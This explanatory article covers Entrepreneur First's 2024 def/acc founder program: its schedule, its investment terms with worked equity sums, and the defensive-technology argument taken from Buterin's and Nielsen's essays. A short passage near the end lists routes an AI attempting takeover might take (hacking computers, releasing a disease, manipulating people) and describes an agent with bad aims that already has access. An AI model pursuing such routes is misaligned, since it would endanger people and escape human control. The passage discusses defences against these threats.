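# Entrepreneur First's def/acc program: the 2024 launch and the case made for it

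## What did Entrepreneur First announce, and when?

Entrepreneur First (EF) is a London investment company that pays people to start technology companies before they have a co-founder or, often, an idea. Matt Clifford and Alice Bentinck founded it in 2011. On 20 May 2024, Clifford announced that he would personally run a small EF program in London that September for people who wanted to build companies around def/acc, short for defensive acceleration. He set out the plan in a post on EF's website, *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024).

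Def/acc means speeding up technology that protects people from major threats, including those that other technology creates. Clifford's examples of such threats included pandemics, cybercrime, powerful AI and nuclear war. He recommended an essay by Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, who had earlier proposed a broader idea called d/acc, which favors technologies that defend people and do not concentrate power. Clifford's version was a theme for founding companies from the start, and his post listed problems he hoped founders would take on. Most of them concerned AI. He asked what a world with millions or billions of AI agents would need to go well, what governments would need against attackers with far stronger cyber tools, and how people could keep a shared sense of reality and some control over their own lives. The last problem was pandemics, natural or engineered.

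EF describes itself as a talent investor, meaning it selects and pays individuals before they have a co-founder, a company or an idea. Most venture capital firms wait for a team with some work to show. EF gathers individuals into a cohort that goes through the program together. According to the venture capital firm Greylock, participants can try working with others in the cohort before they commit to a company.

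By spring 2025 the company had changed its name to Entrepreneurs First, with an s. Press reports from 2024 use the old name, but the launch post on EF's site now uses the new one, so readers can't reliably date a page by the name it uses.

By the time Clifford announced the program, Bentinck had replaced him as EF's chief executive. Clifford had stepped down in December 2023 to work on AI full-time within the company, according to UKTN's *Matt Clifford steps down as Entrepreneur First CEO to focus on AI* (2023).

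### The dates

The post gave a schedule for the next fifteen weeks. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an investor in EF, was to hold a launch event with Clifford in London on 30 May, ten days after the announcement. The early application deadline was 12 June, the final deadline was 17 July, and the last date for joining the program was 2 September. Clifford told people to apply early because he would fill places as he went. He also promised that EF would start helping anyone who was ready as soon as it made them an offer, so some participants may have begun before September.

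EF extended the July deadline to 2 August 2024 for people who decided to apply after hearing Buterin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems. The host, Rob Wiblin, announced the extension in his introduction to the interview that summer and said Buterin's essay had inspired the program. EF may still have had places to fill, or it may only have wanted to reach this audience.

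EF launched the program in May 2024, and the cohort began that autumn. Clifford confirms on his personal website that he ran the program in 2024. Counting from 2 September, the first twelve weeks would have ended on 25 November, and a second twelve weeks straight afterwards would have ended in mid-February 2025. These end dates are calculated from the published plan, and EF may well have left a gap over Christmas.

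Other people went on using the def/acc label, which makes it easy to date EF's program too late. The event page *def/acc hackathon* (2025) advertises a weekend of building prototypes in London from 21 to 23 November 2025, for more than 70 participants. The sponsor was Halcyon Futures, an organization that backs leaders working on resilience to advanced AI. This event was separate from EF's months-long program and took place more than a year after Clifford's cohort began. Two EF interns, Prince and Josh, ran another hackathon, on AI security, where Clifford gave an opening talk. In their account of it, they list the def/acc cohort among the things he had already done.

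### The offer, step by step

Applicants normally came to EF alone. EF gave those it accepted a stipend to cover living expenses for twelve weeks while they looked for a co-founder and tested ideas. Clifford did not give the amount in his post. EF now sets the stipend at £6,000 in London and calls it a "Talent Investment", though its 2024 terms may have been different. It pays the money on signing, subject to identity checks and, where needed, a visa.

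In return, EF got an option to invest at the end of the twelve weeks. If EF declines to invest, it takes no equity and the participant owes nothing back, according to its general program page. EF also reports there that, across its programs, around 80% of participants find a co-founder and settle on an idea within eight weeks. They then prepare to pitch to EF's Investment Committee, which decides who gets money.

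A team that passed would get $125,000 for 8% of the company, plus another $125,000 on looser terms. It would then work with EF for twelve more weeks to prepare to raise a seed round, usually a startup's first substantial sum from outside investors. Clifford wrote that teams could spend this second half in EF's San Francisco office.

*Updating our global pre-seed investment offer to up to $250k* (Bentinck, 2024) gave fuller terms four days after the launch post. The second $125,000 came from Transpose Platform, an investment firm partnered with EF, and was open only to founders who incorporated in Delaware and moved to San Francisco for the second half of the program. A team that stayed in London could therefore count on $125,000, and the widely repeated $250,000 was a maximum. EF was also steering its other startups toward California at the time. *Entrepreneur First hosts first demo day in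 San Francisco after US move* (Lewin, 2024) reported that all 32 companies pitching at EF's event there in April had relocated to the city.

### What the money bought

EF made its $125,000 investment through a SAFE, a contract that gives a startup money now in return for shares at a later funding round. (In some countries it used a local equivalent.) This SAFE converts into a fixed 8% of the company, which puts a price on a business that might be only a few weeks old:

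$125,000 ÷ 0.08 = $1,562,500

That valuation includes EF's own money. Take the $125,000 out and the company itself counted for $1,437,500.

The second $125,000 had no fixed percentage. It was an MFN SAFE, one with a "most favored nation" clause, which lets its holder take the best terms given to later SAFE investors. The term that usually matters is the valuation cap, the highest company valuation at which a SAFE converts. A lower cap gives the investor more shares for the same money. Suppose that the best later SAFE has a cap of $10 million, and that the cap is "post-money", so that it already counts the money raised through SAFEs. The $10 million is an assumption for the sake of the sum, and EF promised nothing of the kind. Then:

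$125,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 1.25%

Adding the fixed 8% gives 9.25%, before new investors in the next share sale dilute everyone. It would be a mistake to call all of this EF's stake. Under the terms Bentinck published, 8% belonged to EF and 1.25% to Transpose. (In its current London terms EF describes the second sum as coming from itself and Transpose together, so the division may have changed since.)

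In Entrepreneur First's own worked example, *Illustrative cap tables*, the startup later raises $1.25 million from other investors through a SAFE with a $12.5 million cap. The MFN SAFE takes the same cap and converts to 1%. If a startup raises no other SAFE with a cap or a discount, the MFN SAFE converts at the price of the first ordinary share sale, which is normally much worse for its holder. The last row below applies that rule to the $40 million valuation in EF's example.

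| Terms the MFN SAFE converts on | Second $125,000 becomes | Both investments together |
|---|---|---|
| Later SAFE with a $10 million cap (assumed) | 1.25% | 9.25% |
| Later SAFE with a $12.5 million cap (EF's example) | 1% | 9% |
| No later SAFE, share sale at a $40 million valuation | about 0.3% | about 8.3% |

The range is narrow because nearly all of what founders gave up was in the fixed 8%. They gave up far more equity for the first $125,000 than for the second. With a $10 million cap, the second $125,000 is invested at a valuation 6.4 times that of the first. Overall, $250,000 for 9.25% implies a valuation of about $2.7 million.

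Under EF's current London terms, the 8% is also protected from dilution by other SAFEs and employee share options until the first ordinary share sale, so the founders absorb that dilution. In EF's example, the three SAFE investors together hold 19%, leaving 81% for the founders and the staff option pool. The share sale then dilutes the SAFE investors too. If new investors put $10 million into a company valued at $40 million before their investment, they own a fifth of it, and a combined holding of 9.25% shrinks to 7.4%, or slightly less if the company enlarges its option pool at the same time.

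### What was different about this program

Clifford wrote that these terms applied to all EF programs, and Bentinck made the same offer to every company that formed at EF's hubs in the United States, Europe and India in 2024 and passed the Investment Committee. Def/acc also came with EF's usual six months of office space, introductions to American advisers, and a chance to pitch to investors at a demo day in San Francisco. EF was therefore not offering more money or taking a smaller share to attract people to defensive technology.

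Clifford named three things that set the program apart. The first was that he would run it personally and advise every team EF funded.

He also offered access to a set of prominent speakers and advisers. Besides Hoffman, he named five people who had agreed to get involved:

- Eric Schmidt, former chief executive and chair of Google
- Kate Bingham, who had chaired the UK's Vaccine Taskforce
- Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic
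- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organization RAND and a former national security official
- Patrick Vallance, formerly the UK government's Chief Scientific Adviser

The people named fit the theme rather well. Their expertise covers pandemics, AI and national security, and several knew from the inside how governments handle such threats. That experience could be more useful than another investor contact to a founder whose first customer might be a health ministry or a defense department. But "agreed to get involved" is vague. Clifford did not specify who would give a single talk and who would advise teams over months, and a list drawn up in May is weak evidence of what participants received in the autumn. The Hoffman evening is also weak evidence, since the post mentions it only as a plan.

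The third difference was that teams already building a company could apply. EF usually accepts only individuals who have not yet started one, but Clifford was willing to take a very small number of existing teams for this program. They would go through the same program, but EF would invest at the start instead of after twelve weeks, which is a long wait for a young company with salaries to pay. Clifford mentioned no separate price for existing teams. If the usual 8% applied, a team with a working product would have had to accept the same valuation, about $1.56 million, as two people who had met in September. Teams with better offers elsewhere would have had little reason to accept that for the money alone.

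Microsoft also announced that it would provide up to $350,000 in credits for Azure, its cloud service, to startups in what it called EF's "Autumn AI cohort", and identified def/acc as the cohort's theme. The credits pay for computing and cannot cover salaries or rent, but computing can be one of the largest expenses for a company training AI models. It is unclear from Microsoft's wording whether each startup could claim up to $350,000 or the whole cohort shared that sum. EF startups already had access to credits and partnerships that Bentinck valued at more than $200,000, from suppliers including Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Microsoft's headline, however, called Azure the cohort's exclusive cloud partner.

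The Microsoft announcement is undated but is most likely from autumn 2024. It mentions GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, so Microsoft cannot have written it much before the launch post. It invites readers to register interest in future cohorts but doesn't mention applying to the current one, which suggests that applications had already closed.

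## Why answer dangerous technology with more technology?

The case for def/acc takes up only a few paragraphs of the launch post. Set out as premises and a conclusion, Clifford's argument runs like this:

1. Almost everything people value depends on scientific and technological progress.
2. Progress sometimes creates dangerous capabilities, such as nuclear weapons.
3. Society can respond in two broad ways. It can "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating the technology, or "strengthen the shield" by building better defenses.
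4. Better defenses help whatever one believes about regulation.
5. Building them is therefore "close to a free lunch".

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. People disagree sharply about how far governments should regulate AI, but those who want strict rules and those who want none can both welcome faster vaccine development. Clifford wasn't dismissing regulation. In 2023 he had advised the UK government on setting up its AI Safety Institute and co-led the negotiations for its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and he wrote in the post that he was not claiming technology alone would save us.

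The third premise doesn't account for deterrence, which many strategists credit with preventing nuclear war and which is neither a ban nor a shield. Each side holds back because the other could retaliate, and a good enough shield can undermine that threat.

### The two essays

Clifford took much of this from Vitalik Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023). It appeared on 27 November 2023, a month after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's "techno-optimist manifesto", and Fortune (2023) described it as a response to Andreessen. Buterin agreed that technology has made life far better and that delaying it does harm. His chart of life expectancy over the past century shows a steep rise despite dips during the world wars. But he thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed, and he did not expect the pursuit of profit alone to lead in the right direction.

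Buterin's success stories include restrictions on harmful technology as well as defenses against it. The ozone layer is recovering because governments restricted the chemicals that damage it through agreements such as the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap after decades in which concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to fund research. Buterin concluded that new technology often fixes the problems of the old, but only when people set out to make it do so.

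He called his own position d/acc, with the "d" standing for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. His favorite example was Switzerland, where mountains make invasion hard and so help a country with weak central power survive. Where attack is easy, people need a strong protector, who may then be impossible to remove. He credited part of the idea to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. They already used the term "differential technology development" for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

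The essay appealed to people who otherwise agreed on little. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin told Buterin that both Andreessen and a social media account about the fear that AI will kill everyone had shared it approvingly. The essay's argument is meant to work whatever one thinks of regulation, so it needs an audience with a wide range of views.

Clifford also recommended an essay by Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, but did not give its title. It was most likely *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), published two days after Buterin's essay, though Nielsen has written about AI risk elsewhere. Nielsen admired d/acc but had two large doubts about it. One was that safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply because people benefit whether or not they pay. He pointed out that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they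 created.

Nielsen's other doubt concerned "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivial to make once somebody worked out how. He thought the only sensible way to govern such a recipe would be not to discover it. If any exist, d/acc is a good start but nowhere near enough. If this is the essay Clifford meant, he referred his readers to some of the best objections to his own argument.

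### Def/acc, d/acc and e/acc

The "acc" in all these names comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, the view that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible with little restraint. Jezos and bayeslord (2022) based an early statement of this view, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on physics. Buterin has some sympathy for e/acc and describes d/acc as a more selective subspecies of it. He disagrees with e/acc about AI, which he thinks could become a rival to humans as well as a tool, and about weapons. He wrote that enthusiasm for American military technology seems to require believing that America will reliably be on the right side, now and in the future.

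Def/acc is selective about technology in the same way as d/acc, but it is much less clear that it shares Buterin's concern with decentralization. Clifford quoted Buterin on the need to choose which technologies to develop, but left out his point about not concentrating power. When Clifford raised cyberattacks, he asked what governments will need, which treats them as defenders. Buterin, by contrast, wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that the good guys are in charge.

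In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin considers what happens if d/acc drops "decentralized and democratic" and keeps the rest. He answers that the danger often comes from centralized institutions. He cites the possibility that government-funded research started the Covid pandemic, and the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that the virus was airborne. He also gives the milder example of companies that keep their biotechnology closed to public scrutiny.

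But whether a tool sold to a government reduces citizens' freedom depends on what the tool does. One that helps a health ministry secure hospital computers leaves citizens about as free as before, while one that reads everyone's messages to find terrorists makes them less free. A founder could have pitched either in response to Clifford's question. Two of his other questions, on a shared sense of reality and on human agency, are close to Buterin's concerns. Def/acc therefore permits decentralization without requiring it. Clifford has since described the theme more narrowly, as companies that make a future with powerful AI go well, again without mentioning who holds power.

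### What would founders build?

Across his five questions, Clifford suggested only one possible product, "Community notes for everything". The other examples here come from Buterin or are illustrations.

The broadest question is about a world full of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, such as booking a trip, with little supervision. As an illustration, a defensive product might check whom an agent is acting for, cap what it can spend and keep a record so that its owner can reverse mistakes. Buterin similarly thought cryptocurrency wallets should explain what users are about to sign and protect them from scams. He also favored zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving one fact without revealing others. On a website crowded with agents, people could use them to prove that they are unique citizens of a country without revealing their identity.

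A product that defends against cyberattacks would find and repair weaknesses before attackers used them, or limit the damage when they did. Buterin's examples include phones with a separate security chip, hardened operating systems, and browsers that isolate web applications from the rest of the computer. Most of these protect ordinary users directly. Clifford asked about governments, which would also need to detect attacks in progress and keep public services running.

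Community Notes, Clifford's one example, lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts. Its algorithm favors notes that people across the political spectrum approve of, rather than simply the most popular ones, so one faction can't easily vote its own version of events to the top. Buterin had proposed building something like it into browsers to cover the whole internet, and Clifford's "for everything" may be a reference to that. The harder problem is that people often disagree about who the attacker is. Buterin separates "info defense" from cyber defense for this reason. Almost everyone agrees that a thief breaking into a wallet is in the wrong, but far fewer agree about a disputed news story.

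Human agency is the least like defense of the five, since people could lose control of their lives without anyone attacking them. Buterin's modest example is image software that lets a person and an AI revise a picture together, whereas most image generators take one instruction and do the rest. His ambitious example is a brain-computer interface. Nielsen, who is more pessimistic, argues that technology gives control to the people who make the tools, even when the code is open, because hardly anyone has the skill or time to change it.

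For pandemic defense, Buterin lists air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, wastewater monitoring, cheap tests and nasal-spray vaccines that people could give themselves. His 2025 essay imagines an outbreak in 2042 in which pocket devices detect the virus in the air, and 60% of people wear masks when warned and stay home if they test positive. In this scenario, these precautions and air filtering are enough to end the outbreak.

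Some invented numbers show how that could work. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filtering halves this to 1.5. If 60% of people take precautions that cut the infections they cause by two-thirds, then:

1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 2/3) = 0.9

An outbreak shrinks when this figure is below 1. No single measure here would have brought it below 1, and 40% of people did nothing.

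### Is it close to a free lunch?

Clifford's example of a shield is missile defense. He wrote that Annie Jacobsen's book *Nuclear War: A Scenario* would end happily after a few pages if we had better missile defense. This is an awkward example because missile defense is the classic case of a shield that can lead rivals to build more weapons. Suppose a country believes it must be able to land 100 warheads to deter an attack. If its rival's shield stops half of all incoming warheads, it needs 200, and if the shield stops 90%, it needs 1,000. When missiles are cheaper than interceptors, both sides may spend a great deal and end up no safer.

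The United States and the Soviet Union accepted enough of this reasoning to limit their missile defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons as a response to American missile defense. Defenders of missile shields can answer that the Soviet arsenal kept growing under the treaty until the mid-1980s, so shields were not the only cause. They can also point out that Jacobsen's scenario opens with a North Korean launch, and a shield against a few missiles need not threaten a large arsenal. But Russia and China have to trust that the shield will stay small.

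Buterin has a better answer, though it defends def/acc in general and not the example Clifford used. He considers resilient infrastructure more underrated than missile interceptors, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than the blasts and initial radiation. Producing food and power locally would save lives without giving a rival much reason to add warheads.

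Dual use is a wider problem, since many tools can serve both attack and defense. Nielsen notes that countries with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive, and that a group could kill people by withholding a vaccine, though that doesn't make the vaccine a weapon. A clearer example is an AI system that finds flaws in software, which can help people repair those flaws or exploit them.

Buterin expected this objection and replied that "freedom" is also vague at the edges, yet people still find it a useful principle. His reply works for air filters, which are very hard to use against anyone, but not for AI that finds software flaws, where a lot depends on who gets the tool first. Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start in April 2026 by launching Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software.

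Glasswing is also the best available test of the objection that a defense protects nobody until somebody deploys it. Citing a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the maintainers of the affected software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September and only 15 more fixes.

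VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, uses a stricter count of fixes and lists 217, while Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 (Anthropic, 2026). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, while the 217 are only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. Coopersmith (2026) posted an earlier version of the dashboard to a security mailing list, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so the figures can be compared over time.

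| Anthropic's figures | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unpatched flaws tripled even though the share patched doubled, but some of the reported flaws aren't real. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without having outside experts check them, and it warns that these may include false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received. According to Poireault, he found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor.

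The speed at which people can review and fix software flaws limits progress. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which the company had reviewed about 6,000. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to understand each report, write a fix and release it, and users have to install it.

There are decent replies. Patches take time, so the count will lag behind the discoveries. The ledger also leaves out what Glasswing's partners fix in their own products, and Anthropic reported in an earlier update that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual. VulnCheck itself found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic, so the backlog has not yet led to a wave of attacks. (It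 may also mean that many of these flaws were never much use to an attacker.)

In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading AI models from mid-2026 try to patch six serious and complicated software flaws. The models seldom closed every route of attack without also changing how the software behaved. Six hard cases can't show how AI does on ordinary flaws, and newer models may do better, but a maintainer would be unwise to accept such patches unchecked. This is mildly encouraging for a def/acc founder, since checking and repair seem to be the work in short supply. But it is less encouraging for the idea that defensive technology is a free lunch, because somebody has to pay for the checking.

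None of these defenses makes an AI system's own aims safe. A company can protect its network against every outside attacker and still give its passwords to an AI agent with bad aims. Buterin admitted in 2023 that his list of defenses did not yet deal with superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than people. By 2025 he had a partial answer. An AI trying to take over would probably have to hack computers, release a disease or manipulate people, and defenses against those things work whether the attacker is a human or a machine. That is a good reason to build them, but they cover only the routes people have thought of and do little about an AI that already has the access it needs.

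Buterin said the criticism he found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who argued that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, the world can't wait for better defenses and must also slow down the dangerous work. He had not proposed a specific way to do that in 2023. In his 2025 essay he proposed legal liability for harm done with AI. It could fall on users, on the companies that build or offer the systems, and on the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give those owners a strong reason to buy better security.

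If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit each week, and the permit could not cover some machines and exclude others. Liability and the computing cut both restrain dangerous technology, which fits the idea of a free lunch less well than it fits Clifford's remark that technology alone won't save us. Buterin regards both measures as stopgaps, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. He would use the extra time to build defenses.

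## Why would an investor in individuals choose this theme?

Clifford's explanation in the launch post starts with his work in government. In spring 2023 he helped design the Frontier AI Taskforce, a UK body for AI safety research that later became the AI Safety Institute. TIME reported that it was modeled on the Vaccine Taskforce, which Kate Bingham had chaired. That August, the government chose Clifford and Jonathan Black of the Blavatnik School of Government to lead preparations for the Bletchley Park summit, according to UKTN's *DSIT appoints Entrepreneur First chief to lead AI safety summit* (2023). Clifford spent ten weeks on the summit and two more handing over.

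Clifford wrote that when he returned to EF, he asked himself what he could do in the private sector to help make AI go well, and decided to help people build defensive AI companies. Framing the question this way had already narrowed his options a good deal. A charity, a research grant or another government job might also have strengthened defenses, but he doesn't compare companies with any of these in the post.

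Some of the missing reasoning is in Clifford's interview with the podcast ChinaTalk in March 2024, two months before the launch. He said that founding a company gives most ambitious people more flexibility and room to grow than any other use of their ambition. While discussing science funding, he also warned that everything looks like a nail to someone with only a hammer, and said he had spent his career getting talented people to follow a particular path. The warning applies rather well to def/acc, since he had been helping people start companies for twelve years when he concluded that AI defense needed more of them. His background doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to want more argument than the post gives.

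### Other possible motives

Clifford came close to saying that he also wanted to attract founders who care about AI safety. When he stepped down as chief executive in December 2023, he predicted in a LinkedIn post, quoted by UKTN, that the next generation's greatest talents would be drawn to capturing AI's benefits safely, and said he looked forward to finding and supporting the founders among them. He told ChinaTalk that he had also just seen a clear mission attract strong people to the AI Safety Institute. It is a fairly safe inference that he designed the def/acc program to do the same.

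He may also have wanted a different job. He told ChinaTalk that as chief executive he had spent less and less time with founders, and that he hadn't started EF to run a money management business. Running a small program himself would have put him back among founders, although a program on any theme would have done that.

EF may also have wanted to stand out among investors, though there is less evidence for this. Its money came on the usual terms, so it could use the theme and the advisers to attract someone who had a good job at an AI company or an offer from elsewhere. This is also an inference, and Clifford's post doesn't give it as a reason.

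EF's finances probably made it easier to try a themed program, though they don't explain why it picked this theme. In *TiB 221*, a 2022 issue of his newsletter, Clifford announced that EF had raised $158 million as a company instead of as a fund. He expected this to let EF take a very long view and change how it funded new companies.

Clifford's other interviews add little. The show notes for his July 2024 appearance on the podcast 20VC (2024) list a discussion of whether AI favors attackers or defenders, but nothing on why he started the program. In a16z crypto's *Where innovation happens*, which came out that summer, he talks at length about finding founders and never mentions def/acc. (He may have recorded it before the launch.)

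### Adding companies to a field that has few

In the a16z crypto interview, Clifford explains why EF's model might suit the theme. He argues that an investor who wants more great founders can't wait for talented people to realize they should start companies, and has to create a path for them.

Suppose twenty people in Britain know enough to build a good detector for engineered viruses, and all of them work in universities, government laboratories or large companies. An investor who waits for pitches will hear none, however much money it has. EF can approach several of the twenty and pay them to spend twelve weeks looking for a co-founder, which may produce a company that would not otherwise exist.

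This works only if a shortage of founders is holding the field back. If the twenty stayed in their jobs because nobody would buy the detector, EF would be helping them start a company without customers.

In *TiB 221*, Clifford cited evidence that extremely talented people who would not normally start companies do better than the average local entrepreneur when something compels them to found one. That is encouraging for a researcher who has never thought of founding a company. But a stipend doesn't compel anyone, and the people who accept it may already have been tempted to start one.

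Clifford told ChinaTalk that EF looks for people determined enough to put up with businesses that involve a lot of friction, such as long sales cycles or heavy regulation. A company selling to a health ministry needs founders like that. But EF mostly recruits new graduates and people in their first five years of work, who give up less by leaving a job. Few of them will know how a ministry buys things or whom to call there. The former officials among the program's advisers might have helped with that.

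### Finding a co-founder in a smaller group

A theme also reduces the number of possible partners, and the number of pairs falls faster than the number of people. Fifty people can form 1,225 different pairs, while twenty can form only 190. (The twenty is an assumption, since Clifford promised only a "small" cohort.)

But for someone set on building defensive technology, a themed cohort of twenty offers far more potential partners than a general cohort of fifty in which only five people want to do that work. Those five could form just ten pairs among themselves. The theme's breadth reduced this advantage somewhat, because a vaccine researcher and a specialist in disinformation may both care about defense and still have no company they could sensibly build together.

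Even in a general cohort, many people never find a lasting partner. In *My Experience at Entrepreneur First*, Castillo (2023) described the Berlin program he joined in autumn 2022 with roughly 50 others. Participants met in something like speed dating, teamed up to test an idea on customers, and split up if it didn't work. Anyone without a team after eight weeks had to leave but kept the full stipend.

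Participants formed 49 teams, according to a count Castillo credits to another cohort member, and 13 of those teams pitched to EF's Investment Committee. Roughly half the participants had no team at the end of the three-month phase. These figures are consistent, since 13 teams of two would be 26 people, or about half the cohort. They also suggest that participants tried about two teams each. Castillo tried three, and the committee turned down the last one.

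This is one participant's record of a different program, in another city and two years earlier. EF's own figure of 80% finding a co-founder sounds much better, but it covers only the first eight weeks, and teams can break up afterwards. EF doesn't seem to hide the odds from participants. *Entrepreneur First London* (2019), another participant's account, opens with EF telling the group that most of them won't make it to the end.

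At Berlin's rate, a cohort of twenty would send about five teams to the committee, which would reject some. Breakups aren't all waste, and Castillo wrote that he would definitely do the program again. But producing a large number of defensive companies would take many such cohorts, or a much bigger one.

People who join for a cause may also be harder to move to a new idea. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, told Clifford that entrepreneurs are happy to change direction, but that he couldn't see someone who cares about AI safety switching to transit policy. Clifford largely agreed, and said he would look in both groups for people who believe their own actions change the world. That is a good test of character, but a def/acc team whose first product fails may still have to choose between a better business outside the theme and a worse one within it.

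### Why companies and not nonprofits?

Clifford's post takes it for granted that companies are the right vehicle. Prince and Josh, the EF interns behind the AI security hackathon, made the case for companies in 2025 with a formula:

impact = magnitude × direction

Prince and Josh think most people in AI safety attend to direction, which is whether the work makes the world safer, and neglect magnitude, which is how much of it gets done. A nonprofit can grow only as fast as donors allow, while a startup can draw on the much larger pool of venture capital. They add that existing safety organizations can't grow fast enough to employ everyone who wants to work in the field. They also expect safety researchers to make good founders, because it takes ambition, curiosity and technical skill to enter such an unusual specialty. That may be too hopeful, since researchers who are good at seeing how a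 plan could fail may not enjoy asking investors to fund one.

Some invented numbers show both the appeal of the formula and its danger. Let direction run from −1, entirely harmful, to 1, entirely helpful.

| | Magnitude | Direction | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful nonprofit | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Startup that is only partly about safety | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| The same startup after its aims drift | 100 | −0.1 | −10 |

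The startup does over three times as much good as the nonprofit, even though its aims are much less pure. But if those aims drift modestly, it does more harm than good, and a larger company does more harm.

Prince and Josh ask how founders can keep hiring people who share the mission and stop the profit motive from working against it. They admit this is tough, but offer the reassurance that several AI safety startups already exist, such as Goodfire and Lakera, along with organizations that want to fund more. These examples show that people can start and finance such companies, but not that the companies will keep to their purpose as they grow.

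Clifford is more optimistic about founders' characters. In a later interview, the Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*, he rejects the idea, which he thinks is common in technology, that people are simply their incentives. He says that virtue is real and that good choices can bend very powerful forces. He may be right, but founders who have sold much of their company to investors no longer make all of its decisions.

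Venture investors also need magnitude for their own reasons. Suppose EF puts $125,000 into each of ten teams and nine fail. Suppose too that later funding rounds cut its 8% of the survivor to 4%. To get back three times its $1.25 million, EF needs that one company to be worth:

$3,750,000 ÷ 0.04 = $93,750,000

A sound business worth $10 million would return only $400,000, so it would be a poor venture investment even if it protected many people.

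### Two products

How well the formula works depends a lot on who pays. A bank, for example, might buy software that stops outsiders from hijacking its AI agents. If it expects to lose $2 million a year to such attacks and the software would halve that, the software is worth up to $1 million a year to the bank. Each sale protects another customer and helps pay for a better product, so the company's growth also improves safety. But the bank has little reason to pay for preventing harm that falls only on other people. Buterin's proposal to make users of AI liable for the damage would give it a reason to do so.

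Suppose a network that tests a city's wastewater for unfamiliar viruses costs $20 million a year and prevents an average of $1 billion a year in harm worldwide, 1% of it in that city. The city would spend $20 million to save itself $10 million, so it wouldn't buy the network, although the total benefit is 50 times the cost. This is Nielsen's point about public goods. Venture capital could pay for the sensors and staff for a few years, but it couldn't make the purchase worthwhile for the city. A national government might buy the network if, say, 5% of the benefit fell within its borders, since it would save $50 million.

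Clifford knew this problem from his other job, as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds ambitious research. He told a16z crypto that the most important strategic question ARIA had faced was who its customer would be. DARPA, the American agency it imitates, can develop things for the Department of Defense, but ARIA has no such buyer. ARIA decided to turn discoveries into startups. But a startup also needs a customer, and the wastewater network's customer is probably a government again.

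In the same interview Clifford said that startups succeed only if they make something so valuable that someone will pay for it, and that they can't extract value, only create it. Later in the conversation, though, he said that some of the last cryptocurrency boom had felt "pretty extractive". A payment shows that a product is valuable to the buyer, but not that it is good for everyone else, since criminals will also pay for software that finds flaws. A product can also be valuable even if nobody pays for it, as in the wastewater example.

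### Would the companies make AI safer?

A 2025 guide to AI safety entrepreneurship listed the def/acc program but cautioned that it would probably produce a wide variety of startups, only some of which would help reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster). Others, according to the guide, might make autonomous weapons or medical diagnosis software, which would generally not increase that risk but might not reduce it either.

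This is useful advice for someone choosing where to work on existential risk, but it isn't evidence that EF broke a promise. Clifford's post covered pandemics and cybercrime as well as AI, and said that def/acc wasn't only about military technology, which implies that some of it could be military. Microsoft described the cohort's theme just as broadly. Medical diagnosis is a less natural fit. The post praises an EF company that uses AI to screen for cancer, but as an example of progress in general. An ordinary diagnostic tool would match one of the five problems Clifford listed only if it helped detect outbreaks.

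The breadth was also practical, because a narrower theme would have left even fewer possible co-founders. Prince and Josh made the same choice on a smaller scale when they called their hackathon "AI security" instead of "AI safety" to attract more people. A broad theme brings in more founders but allows less control over what they build. By the standard of Clifford's post, a company that protects hospitals from ransomware would be a clear success, but a donor who cares only about preventing human extinction might see little reason to support it.

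## What came of the program?

The program produced companies, but it is hard to say which ones. Prince and Josh, the EF interns, wrote that the def/acc cohort had created companies building defensive technology, but they didn't name any. On his website, Clifford follows his sentence about the program with a list of nine companies that EF has funded, but he doesn't connect any of them to the program. EF does not seem to have published the number of participants or a full list of the companies, or to have announced a second cohort.

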